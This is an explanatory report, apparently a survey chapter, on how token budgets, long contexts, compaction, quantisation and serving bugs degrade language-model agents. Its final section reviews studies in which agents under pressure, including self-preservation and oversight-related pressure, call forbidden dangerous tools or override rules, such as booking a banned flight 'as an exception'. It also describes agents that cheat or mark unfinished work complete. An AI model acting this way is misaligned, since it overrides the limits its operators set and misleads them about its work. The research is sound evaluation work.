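Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads a model. Their experiment can't distinguish this from a simpler explanation, that a response cut off by the limit often contains no answer. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem on GSM8K by allowing 256 tokens for reasoning and a separate 256 for the answer, so the model could still answer even when its reasoning was cut off. Qwen3-8B scored 67.6% this way, compared with 87.0% when it answered directly in 256 tokens. The unfinished reasoning therefore does seem to have misled the model on problems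 it could otherwise solve.

On harder problems, unfinished reasoning can still help a model answer. Nie and colleagues selected 106 MATH-500 problems on which the model had failed to finish either a direct answer within 512 tokens or its reasoning within 1,024. Taking an answer directly from the unfinished reasoning gave 10.4% accuracy. When the model was given that reasoning and a new token budget for the answer, accuracy was 35.8%.

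Small budgets also lowered the scores of a leading commercial model. Zeng and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro to think for at most 2,048 tokens, and it averaged 54.4% on four sets of competition problems. With about 8,000 tokens, it averaged 88.0%. On the hardest set, its score rose from 10% to 80%.

### Repairing the loss

A higher token limit would let some slow chains of reasoning finish, but a model stuck in a loop would probably just keep repeating itself. Twist and colleagues tested seven small open models on six sets of programming tasks. Of the responses that used all 32,000 tokens on reasoning, 94% contained a loop, meaning at least 2,000 characters of text that repeated three or more times. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no loop.

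Separate budgets for reasoning and answering avoid this. In the version that Nie and colleagues tested on MATH-500, the model first tries a direct answer in 512 tokens, and the software accepts it if the model finishes. Otherwise the model reasons up to a second limit. If that limit cuts the chain off, the software passes the unfinished reasoning back to the model, with reasoning switched off and a new budget for the answer. The gain follows from the earlier formula:

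gain = (1 − F) × (accuracy with a separate answer budget − accuracy of cut chains)

No reasoning chains finished on the 106 hard problems, so F is zero and the gain is the full difference, 35.8 − 10.4 = 25.4 points. On all 500 problems, the gain shrinks as more chains finish. The separate answer budget raised accuracy from 55.0% to 67.2% with 2,048 tokens for reasoning, and from 71.8% to 74.0% with 4,096. Answering directly scored 68.4% at the 2,048-token limit, so the separate budget recovered most of the accuracy lost to reasoning, but reasoning still scored 1.2 points lower than answering directly.

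A better method of extracting answers raised the score to 78.8%. Taking the most common of five direct answers to each problem scored 76.6% with about the same number of generated tokens, and the difference was not statistically significant. Using the separate-budget answer whenever fewer than three of the five direct answers agreed scored 83.6%, so the two methods seem to fail on different problems.

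Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 56.0% when they reserved half of a 512-token budget for the answer. They conclude that reasoning this short is too poor to help, even when the answer has room. But the average length and the share of responses that hit the limit were also exactly the same with and without the reservation, so the reservation may not have taken effect. The test with 256 tokens for each part is better evidence for their conclusion.

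Twist and colleagues let each model reason up to a set point, then inserted the marker that ends reasoning, which left the rest of a single 32,000-token budget for writing the program. CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model for programming, solved almost 20 percentage points more tasks on its first attempt, while its average output fell from roughly 20,000 tokens to 13,000. Llama-R1-8B went from about 300,000 tokens per correct answer to 61,000. These are best cases, because the researchers picked the best cutoff for each model after seeing the results. The larger Qwen models, which seldom ran out of tokens, gained little or nothing.

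Asking a model for shorter reasoning is easier but less dependable. A request to use no more than 8,000 reasoning tokens cut the share of responses above that length from 36% to 22% for OLMo3-7B, but it had a much smaller effect on most of the other models and made OpenReason-7B worse. A prompt to consider only points such as inputs, outputs and edge cases reduced Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. Prompts of this kind lowered Qwen3-32B's score by at least 17 points, although it had rarely run out of tokens without them. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 4,945 tokens when told to stay within 2,048.

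Zeng and colleagues instead trained models to reason more briefly. Before training, cutting Qwen3-4B's budget from 8,192 tokens to 2,048 reduced its average score from 62.4% to 31.9%, and 93.3% of its responses hit the limit. After training, it scored 61.0% with one method and 62.3% with the other, using averages of about 1,900 and 2,000 tokens respectively. Training can therefore save tokens with little loss of accuracy. However, the trained models still had 8,192 tokens available and averaged more than 2,048 on the hardest problems, so these results don't show how they would score under the stricter limit.

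Of the available fixes, answering without reasoning takes the fewest resources, and on easy problems with small budgets it is also the most effective. But it gives up any benefit from reasoning. In the programming study, reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score by 25 points on one set of competition problems and 30 on another. Switching reasoning off may also change how often an agent invents results or obeys planted instructions, which mathematics scores don't measure.

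### Too much reasoning

Reasoning can lower accuracy even when nothing cuts it off. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, tested 53 models on 14 simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding its average. Microsoft's Phi-4 family includes ordinary models and versions trained to reason at length:

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
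| Phi-4 | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 69.5% | 6,781 |
| Phi-4-mini | 54.6% | 292 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 |

The full-size model did worse with reasoning and used 16 to 18 times as many tokens. The small model did much better with it, perhaps because it made more mistakes that extra steps could fix. The versions differ in training, so the table can't show that longer reasoning alone caused the losses. GPT-5 and OpenAI's earlier o-series models have a setting that changes how much the same model reasons, which allows a cleaner comparison. Srivastava and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from low to high effort on these tasks.

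A reasoning chain can go wrong when the model reopens questions it has already settled. Zeng and colleagues looked at where the word "Wait" appeared in one chain. Early on, it came before the model noticed that it had misread the problem. Much later, the model wrote "Wait" and then used about 700 tokens questioning a step it had already confirmed.

### Agents with limited turns, tools and tokens

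Most of these experiments grade a single response to a single question. An agent produces many responses, and the limit on each can stop the model before it writes its tool call. If 1% of responses were truncated like this and the harness treated each missing tool call as the end of the run, only about 61% of 50-turn runs would avoid being cut short. A harness that detects the truncation and asks the model to continue would avoid most of that loss. The problem still occurs in Terminal-Bench 4.0. Twist and colleagues limit their conclusions to single responses because tools and repeated turns may change how a model uses its budget.

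Operators can also limit an agent's tool calls over a whole run. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a fixed number of web searches and a fixed number of page visits to answer questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 10.3% correctly when allowed 10 uses of each tool, 10.5% when allowed 30, and 12.6% when allowed 100.

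Cutting the allowance by 90% therefore lowered the score by 2.3 points, far less than the token limits reduced scores on single questions. The decomposition explains the difference, because a limit hurts only the runs that reach it, and few did. With 100 searches available, the agent used about 14 on average and then stopped, either because it judged its answer good enough or because it judged that it was stuck. The formula should hold for agents as well, but an agent with a budget won't necessarily lose the 30 points or more seen in single-question tests.

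Liu and colleagues raised the agent's score by adding a short note after every tool result, giving the number of uses spent and left. The score rose to 12.8% with 10 uses of each tool and to 14.6% with 100. Across three models and three sets of questions, the gains ranged from 1.0 to 2.6 points. With an allowance of 10, the agent searched slightly more often and opened nearly twice as many pages, so the note did not make it give up early. The first note also advised the agent on how to behave at different budget levels, and this advice may account for part of the gain. Several of the gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

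Telling an agent its budget seems less effective at restraining use than at encouraging it. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) tested models on function-calling tasks in which each tool call had a cost. The models knew the cost and their remaining budget, but they did not reliably make fewer calls as the cost rose. Under the same budget, results improved when a separate predictor chose the questions that most needed a tool. The contrast between encouraging and restraining use is tentative because the two experiments used different tasks and models.

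Agents are also poor at recognising when they are likely to fail. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to estimate, at each step, the minimum and maximum budget they would still need, and to warn the user when they were unlikely to finish. The five leading models tested were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks they would probably fail. More capable agents were only somewhat better at judging their budgets (a correlation of about 0.35). Stopping early saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs, and training made the agents better at stopping and giving warnings. An operator would also want to know how many otherwise successful runs early stopping would end.

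Very large budgets don't remove these problems. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens to turn a language model's ability at a task into something cheaper to run at scale. Many agents used up the budget, and the harness stopped them. When the researchers let agents exceed the limit, some improved substantially, but most runs still fell short of what the underlying model could do by itself.

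One agent in that study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, failed with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, almost its whole budget. When it opened an input file, the tool returned only the first part, with a warning that it had capped the output at 50 KB. The agent wrote an incomplete set of 49 answers and marked the task complete. More tokens could not have helped, because the agent had treated part of the file as the whole.

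Search agents can fail in a similar way when they retrieve the wrong information. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) tested three models at four budget levels on questions that require several linked searches. Controlling how the agent used its budget helped in some settings, but a larger budget did not always improve the result. Revising the final answer could not correct a run that had retrieved the wrong information.

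With a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B scored 56.9% on grade-school mathematics when it reasoned first and 93.1% with reasoning switched off. On harder problems, where it had 2,048 tokens for reasoning, adding a separate token budget for its answer raised its score from 55.0% to 67.2%.

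## Long contexts, compressed models and serving errors

A token budget limits how much a model may write. The model's answers also depend on how much it has to read and on how the provider stores and runs it. The user sees the same model name even when these conditions differ.

### What fills an agent's context

A language model keeps nothing between turns, so the harness sends it the history of the run each time. This text, called the context, starts with standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. Every turn adds the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's result. If each row of the March sales table takes 20 tokens, reading all 2,000 rows adds 40,000 tokens, which stay in the context on every later turn.

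The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. It is about 130,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2 and a million for Claude Opus 4.6. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), successful agent runs averaged 8,800 tokens for software repairs, 35,300 for web research and 122,800 for office work. Longer jobs, such as building a program from scratch, can produce several hundred thousand.

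### The same question in more text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how well 18 models find one sentence in a long text. The question and the sentence stayed the same while the amount of irrelevant text grew. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the wording of the sentence was less similar to the question. In a second test, the models answered 306 questions about past conversations, using either the relevant passages (about 300 tokens) or the full history (about 113,000 tokens). Every model did better with the short version, and although reasoning raised scores on both versions, a gap remained. Chroma sells search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but it published the code for repeating the tests.

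Chroma added sentences that nearly answered the question, such as a professor's writing advice when the question asked for a classmate's. When they failed, Claude models tended to reply that they could not find the answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer.

Near misses like these may reduce accuracy more than length does. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) tested five small open models on looking up a value in a text. With neutral filler, four of the five stayed at 97% accuracy or above in contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, and one did so up to 32,000. When the filler consisted of statements in the same form as the evidence, accuracy dropped to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a conflicting value for the same item.

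The paper also casts doubt on earlier evidence that length alone does harm. Researchers had hidden the extra tokens from the model but kept their positions, and accuracy still fell. In the new tests, hiding 32,000 tokens lowered accuracy on a lookup task by 46 points, while leaving the same filler visible did not lower it. The earlier drop therefore seems to have come from the hiding itself. But the models in Chroma's tests lost accuracy even with unrelated filler, so competing statements probably aren't the whole explanation when matching a question to its answer takes some inference. An agent's history contains plenty of competing statements anyway, such as old versions of a file and results of tests that it has since fixed.

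Average scores can hide some of the effect of irrelevant text. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put such text before questions and found that individual answers flipped between right and wrong while average accuracy changed little. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, average accuracy rose on three of four question sets.

### Agents with more data to search

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured how agents perform when the request stays the same but the data they have to search grows from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Its 15 tasks include collecting final exam dates from emails and a university website. Each score covers 75 test cases, and all four models date from late 2025.

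| Data to search | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96.0% | 72.0% | 64.0% | 78.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 84.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| 256,000 tokens | 14.7% | 21.3% | 17.3% | 6.7% |

This decline has other causes besides length. With more data, an agent that has to list every exam must go through more courses and has more chances to make a mistake. Some models also exceeded their context windows. Claude Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens, but its runs with 128,000 tokens of data reached about 433,000, so the harness cut the oldest text and the agent had to call its tools again to get it back. GPT-5.2 gives a cleaner comparison because its runs reached about 141,000 tokens, well within its window of 400,000. Its score still fell by 33 points between 8,000 and 128,000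 tokens of data.

Many agents stopped searching too soon. Once the data passed 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls levelled off for most models, even though there was more data to read. In one run, an agent looking for certain products fetched the first 100 of more than 200, found no match and stopped. Another run had a different kind of error: the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. Neither kind of mistake produces an error message, so a user would have to check the work to find it.

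On the puzzles in *AgentLongBench* (2026), Grok-4.1 kept its score above 50 with contexts of up to 2 million tokens, while open models' scores became negligible by 1 million.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, argues that agents become less reliable because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. Nine models carried out chains of up to 32 operations, such as updates to account balances. Success fell as the chains grew longer. The decline was about as fast when the model received all the operations in one message, and faster when the harness kept only a shortened history. The tasks were artificial, and the models were small or old, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Thirty-two short operations probably fill only a small part of a modern context window, so the experiment can't rule out a separate effect of length in much longer runs. It is better evidence that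 shortening the history itself reduces success.

### Clearing and summarising old context

Most harnesses shorten the history by compaction. When the context nears its limit, often at 90–95% of the window, the harness asks the model to summarise its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. Some harnesses also delete old tool results. The basic difficulty with compaction, *KVMem* (2026) points out, is that the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what later steps will need.

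Compaction can still help, because a run that fills its context window may fail. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), compaction raised the share of software tasks that a 27-billion-parameter model solved in long sessions by 12.3 percentage points, but the gain disappeared under a tight time limit. The paper appears to be a test of the developers' own product, and the result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.043).

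Zeng, Huang and He compared several methods with 128,000 tokens of data:

| Method | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 21.3% | 10.7% |
| Deleting old tool results | 40.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Summarising the history | 36.0% | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Showing the space left in the context | 41.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Notes in files | 44.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Calling tools from code | 49.3% | 30.7% | 24.0% |

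One test case is worth 1.3 points, so the small effects of deleting and summarising could be chance. Calling tools from code was the only method that clearly helped all three models. The model writes a program that calls the tools, reads their long results and returns only what the model needs, so most of the data never enters the context. The program can also go through every page of a catalogue without stopping early. With this method, GPT-5.2 recovered about a third of the points it had lost beyond 8,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 34.0% to 40.0%, and to 49.3% with Anthropic's own version of the feature.

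Chen and colleagues measured how well an agent can continue a task when a summary replaces its history. They took 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run of each partway, and had a model compress the history to a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with only as many actions as the successful run had needed from that point. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across 12 summarising models, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the highest rate of the 12.

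These figures somewhat overstate the damage. Even with its full history, an agent would sometimes need more actions than one successful run took, and an agent that solves a task 80% of the time has about an even chance of solving it three times in a row. Compression to a tenth is also severe.

The effect of the summary's timing differed between tasks. In web research, success fell from 52.9% when the summary came a quarter of the way through to 34.6% when it came three-quarters of the way through. In software repair, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. A coding agent can reread the files it has changed, whereas a research agent's findings exist only in its context. When Chen and colleagues gave the coding agent only its partly finished files from the three-quarter point, without a summary, it still solved 71.9% of the tasks.

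Summaries caused failures by leaving things out and by getting them wrong. The agent was more likely to repeat finished work and run out of actions when a summary omitted something critical, and more likely to stop early with a wrong answer when a summary presented a guess as a settled fact. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that recent events also influence the agent's next action less when they are summarized than when they are kept word for word. This matters most after a tool failure or a change of goal, when the agent should act differently.

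An agent can lose its instructions after compaction even if its benchmark score holds steady. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) started compaction at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 38% on replicating research papers when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 60% when it began at 260,000 or later. No compaction method reliably beat an ordinary summary, even when the harness saved the full history in a file the agent could consult.

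In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary of its context omitted an average of 0.92 rules, even though the instructions for writing it explicitly asked for constraints. The tenth omitted 1.93, because a later summary can't restore a rule that an earlier one dropped. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. The omissions don't explain when agents began to cheat, since cheating started before the first summary.

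Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements for what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. Language models did the labelling, and the overall loss was 19% with the first judge and 24.5% with a second. A harness can prevent much of this loss by copying the user's instructions, including any added later, word for word into each new context, as Chen and colleagues did with the original task.

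### Storing a model in fewer bits

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, commonly stored in 16 bits each. Quantisation stores them in fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually runs faster. A model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 GB to about 35 GB at 4 bits.

A weight stored in four bits can take only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With eight bits, the same range has 256 values about 0.006 apart, so no weight moves by more than about 0.003. The model adds up thousands of products of these weights, and many of the rounding errors cancel out. The remaining error can still change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Providers can also quantise the values that a model caches for text it has already read. This cache takes up more memory as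 the context grows.

Quantising a model's weights to 4 bits lowers accuracy by only a point or two in evaluations of single responses. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested whether this holds for agents that call tools over many turns. Individual steps got worse, but final scores stayed flat because a run can still succeed after some failed calls. Quantisation mostly made existing mistakes more frequent. The 16-bit agents sometimes called tools that don't exist, and their 4-bit versions called these same tools about 2.5 times as often. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit agents' calls to nonexistent tools named one that the original had never invented. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) likewise reports that 4-bit coding agents can keep their accuracy while using tools differently and failing in different ways.

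The extra mistakes compressed models make can cancel out their energy savings. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) found some everyday coding and data tasks on which 4-bit agents used more energy per completed task than 8-bit agents, with a median difference of 66%. The 4-bit agents made malformed tool calls and reran tests that had already passed. The 16-bit version never clearly used less energy than the compressed ones, so the results favour choosing the number of bits by energy per completed task rather than giving up compression.

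Lower precision doesn't consistently make agents worse at recovering when a tool fails. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two models under five differently worded prompts. The 8-bit Llama recovered 20.2 percentage points more often than the 4-bit version under one prompt, but between 0 and about 4 points more often under the others. The 4-bit Qwen was 50 points better than the 8-bit version under one prompt and 35 points worse under another, so a test with a single prompt could have favored either version.

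Extreme compression can break an agent. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested three models on tool use in Polish, and their performance collapsed at 2 bits. A 7-billion-parameter model performed about equally well from 8 bits down to 3. Giving it one chance to correct each malformed step raised its success rate at 8 bits from 44.8% to 56.7%, a bigger effect than any change of precision in that range. The same correction step made no difference for an 11-billion-parameter model at 8 or 3 bits.

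Task scores don't measure whether a compressed model still refuses harmful requests or obeys an operator's rules. An operator who relies on those behaviours has to test them separately, on the compressed version.

### Errors on the provider's servers

Anyone can host an open-weight model, whose weights are public. Each host chooses its own hardware, software and precision, so two hosts can sell different versions under the same name. Even a developer that serves its own model may not deliver the same quality everywhere. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025.

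The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a longer context window. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting was much rarer on outside platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

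If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, about a third of 50-request agent runs would include at least one misrouted request. In practice, a user's follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so fewer runs would have been affected, but those runs would have had many bad responses instead of one.

The second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally caused models to give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September.

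The third bug was in the step that picks the next token. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong ones. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until 26 August, when Anthropic removed it because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and perhaps some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

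Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The 4-bit agents' scores likewise stayed flat despite failed tool calls. The evaluations were also noisy, the symptoms differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users' complaints led to the investigation. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It does not report how far task success fell, or what share of requests the second and third bugs affected.

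### Different answers at temperature zero

A working server can also give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most probable token. This can happen because computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

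Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change how the chips split up these sums. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines used this to explain why outputs at temperature zero vary with server load. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The model then generates every later token from a different text, and an agent may call a different tool. This could partly explain the low outcome consistency that the Princeton researchers measured at temperature zero.

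This kind of variation makes some runs better and others worse, but the average should stay the same because neither order of addition is systematically better. A fault lowers the average. Anthropic's third bug, for example, also appeared only at certain batch sizes, but it made answers worse because it removed the best token from consideration.

An operator can't tell from a single changed answer which of the two has happened, and has to run the same tasks many times and compare averages. Small declines are hard to detect even then, because chance alone can move the score from 100 runs by about 9 points in either direction for an agent that succeeds about 70% of the time. Software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size removes the variation caused by batch size, but it usually runs slower and would repeat a wrong answer every time.

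GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% to 38.7% when the data it had to search grew from 8,000 tokens to 128,000. Calling tools from code, which keeps most of that data out of the context, raised the rate to 49.3%.

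## Whether scarcity and pressure make agents break rules

The failures measured so far are mostly wrong or missing answers. A shortage of resources might also lead an agent that can't finish a job within the rules to break them, or to tell the user that it has finished when it hasn't.

Pressure can come from a message or from an obstacle to the agent's task. Suppose the sales agent may read the March table only through the file reader, and its instructions forbid it to log in with an administrator's password it has found. A message might warn the agent that its computing power will drop tonight unless the total arrives. The warning alone changes only the text in the agent's context. Alternatively, the file reader might break, or allow one query when the job needs forty. This affects the agent even if nobody mentions it, because the agent can no longer get the total by the permitted route.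 Experiments on rule-breaking often combine a message with a blocked route, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes.

### A permitted tool that never works

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would use dangerous tools if they had them. Its 979 scenarios cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, in which an agent copies itself or gathers resources without permission. Each scenario gives the agent a job, a task and two simulated tools that could complete it. The instructions forbid one tool by name and describe the damage it would do.

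The permitted tool takes more work because the agent must first collect its inputs with other tools, while the forbidden tool needs none. The permitted tool also always returns an error, even when the agent calls it correctly. The error comes with a notice that the fault lies in the system behind the tool, not in the agent's call. The agent can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

The first round contains no pressure. Up to twelve more rounds follow, each opening with a message more pressing than the last. A round ends when the agent gives up or has taken 12 turns. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or finishes the last round, so it can last 156 turns. The senders rise in rank from automated notices to executives and board members. Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks in all. Every kind combines five scales, and the table gives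 one example of each:

| Kind of pressure | Mildest setting | Most severe setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Deadline over six months away | Deadline within an hour |
| Finances | Revenue down 1–5% | Revenue down over 95% |
| Resource deprivation | 95–99% of processing capacity left | Under 1% left |
| Self-preservation | Rumours of replacing the agent | Replacement 85–99% likely |
| Power-seeking | Influence over the agent's own task | Influence over nearly the whole organisation |
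| Evaluation awareness | Staff review most actions | Staff review only catastrophes |

Sehwag and colleagues ran 12 models and counted the share of scenarios in which each model called the forbidden tool:

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
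| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
| o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

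Ignorance of the rule doesn't explain these rates, because the models answered "no" more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked them directly whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool. The rates also had almost no correlation with general ability, as measured by a popular ranking of chat models.

The last column comes from runs in which the forbidden tool had an innocuous name but the same description and warning. For example, a name about forcing an escalation of privileges became one about enabling direct log access. Renaming the tool raised the average rate by 17 points and nearly quadrupled o4-mini's rate, without making anything scarcer.

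### How much of the increase comes from pressure

The pressured score counts a forbidden call in any round, including the first, so it can hardly be lower than the unpressured score. Under pressure, the agent also has up to thirteen rounds in which to break the rule instead of one.

The extra rounds could matter a lot. GPT-4o called the forbidden tool in 4.7% of first rounds. If it had an independent 4.7% chance in each of thirteen rounds, 46.5% of its runs would contain a forbidden call (1 − 0.953¹³), and the observed figure is 46.1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same calculation predicts 38%, three times the observed rate. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than predicted, with an observed rate of 77.8% against a predicted 39%. The calculation exaggerates the effect of extra rounds, because a model is much more likely to call the forbidden tool in some scenarios than in others, and a model that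 avoids it once will probably avoid it again. Even so, the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% can't be read as the effect of the messages.

The timing of the forbidden calls suggests that the messages had some effect. Of the GPT-4o runs that ended in a forbidden call, 8.5% did so in the first round and 22.3% in the second, after the mildest message. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 4.7% and 35.0%. If the chance of a forbidden call were the same in every round, the second figure would be lower than the first, because fewer runs would remain. By the second round, however, the agent had also seen the permitted tool fail, so the message may not explain the whole increase.

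Giving up is the right response to a broken tool, but an agent that gave up received the next message and had to decide again. GPT-4o gave up in 52.1% of rounds. A real manager who heard that the tool was broken might well repair it or drop the task.

The kind of pressure made little difference. Across the 12 models, the average rate of forbidden calls was 48.2% when messages described dwindling resources, 46.4% with deadlines, 45.3% with threats to replace the agent, and 42.8% with offers of more power, which aren't a form of scarcity. All six kinds of pressure involved insistent messages and a broken tool, which probably explain more of the behaviour than any particular shortage does. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, with rates of 17.3% when messages described dwindling resources and 7.2% when they offered it more power.

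### Rules that block the goal

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, study what they call agentic pressure, the tension that builds when an agent can't reach its goal without breaking a rule. It can come from scarce resources, obstacles such as failing tools, or a user's urging. They contrast this pressure, which arises from the work itself, with threats written into a prompt.

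In a preliminary test for *Agentic Pressure*, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026) lengthened travel-planning runs to more than 50 steps, and in another variant made the tools return occasional errors and partial results. Both changes reduced the share of constraints that the agents' plans met, although nobody had told the agents to hurry. Most of the constraints had little to do with safety, however. The list included a budget and a ban on unauthorised vendors, but also a preferred cuisine and a rule against repeating a restaurant. After fifty steps, an agent may have lost track of these constraints.

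In the main experiment, Jiang and Tang added strict rules to three existing agent benchmarks and a medical scenario, then deliberately chose tasks in which the easiest way to satisfy the user broke a rule. Some tasks had no permitted solution, so the right response was to refuse and explain why. They measured the share of applicable rules the agent followed at each step, averaged over the run. They also measured the share of goals the agent reached, even if it broke a rule on the way. A justified refusal of one of the tasks with no permitted solution counted as a success.

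| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang describe this as a strategic trade, in which agents give up safety to complete the task. That description fits GPT-4o, which reached more goals under pressure, and it may fit Llama. The other three models reached fewer goals. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had the largest fall in rule-following, so if it was trading safety for success, the trade did not work.

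They also argue that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because stronger models write more elaborate excuses. GPT-4o scored the excuses in each agent's reasoning from 0 to 5, giving Qwen3-8B 1.6 and itself 4.6. The two strongest models did lose the most points among the five, apart from Llama's small fall. But both followed a larger share of rules under high pressure than the other three did under low pressure, so an operator choosing by rule-following alone would still pick a stronger model.

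One of their examples separates the effect of urgent wording from the effect of a blocked route. An agent had to get a user to Tokyo by 09:00 under a rule against air travel, and the request stressed urgency. The agent searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and tried alternatives. It then wrote that the user's arrival had to come first and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, the agent met the same obstacle but apologised and explained that no permitted route existed. This is a single case, but it suggests that wording can change the decision even when the obstacle stays the same. It also fits poorly with the idea that agentic pressure is different from pressure in a prompt.

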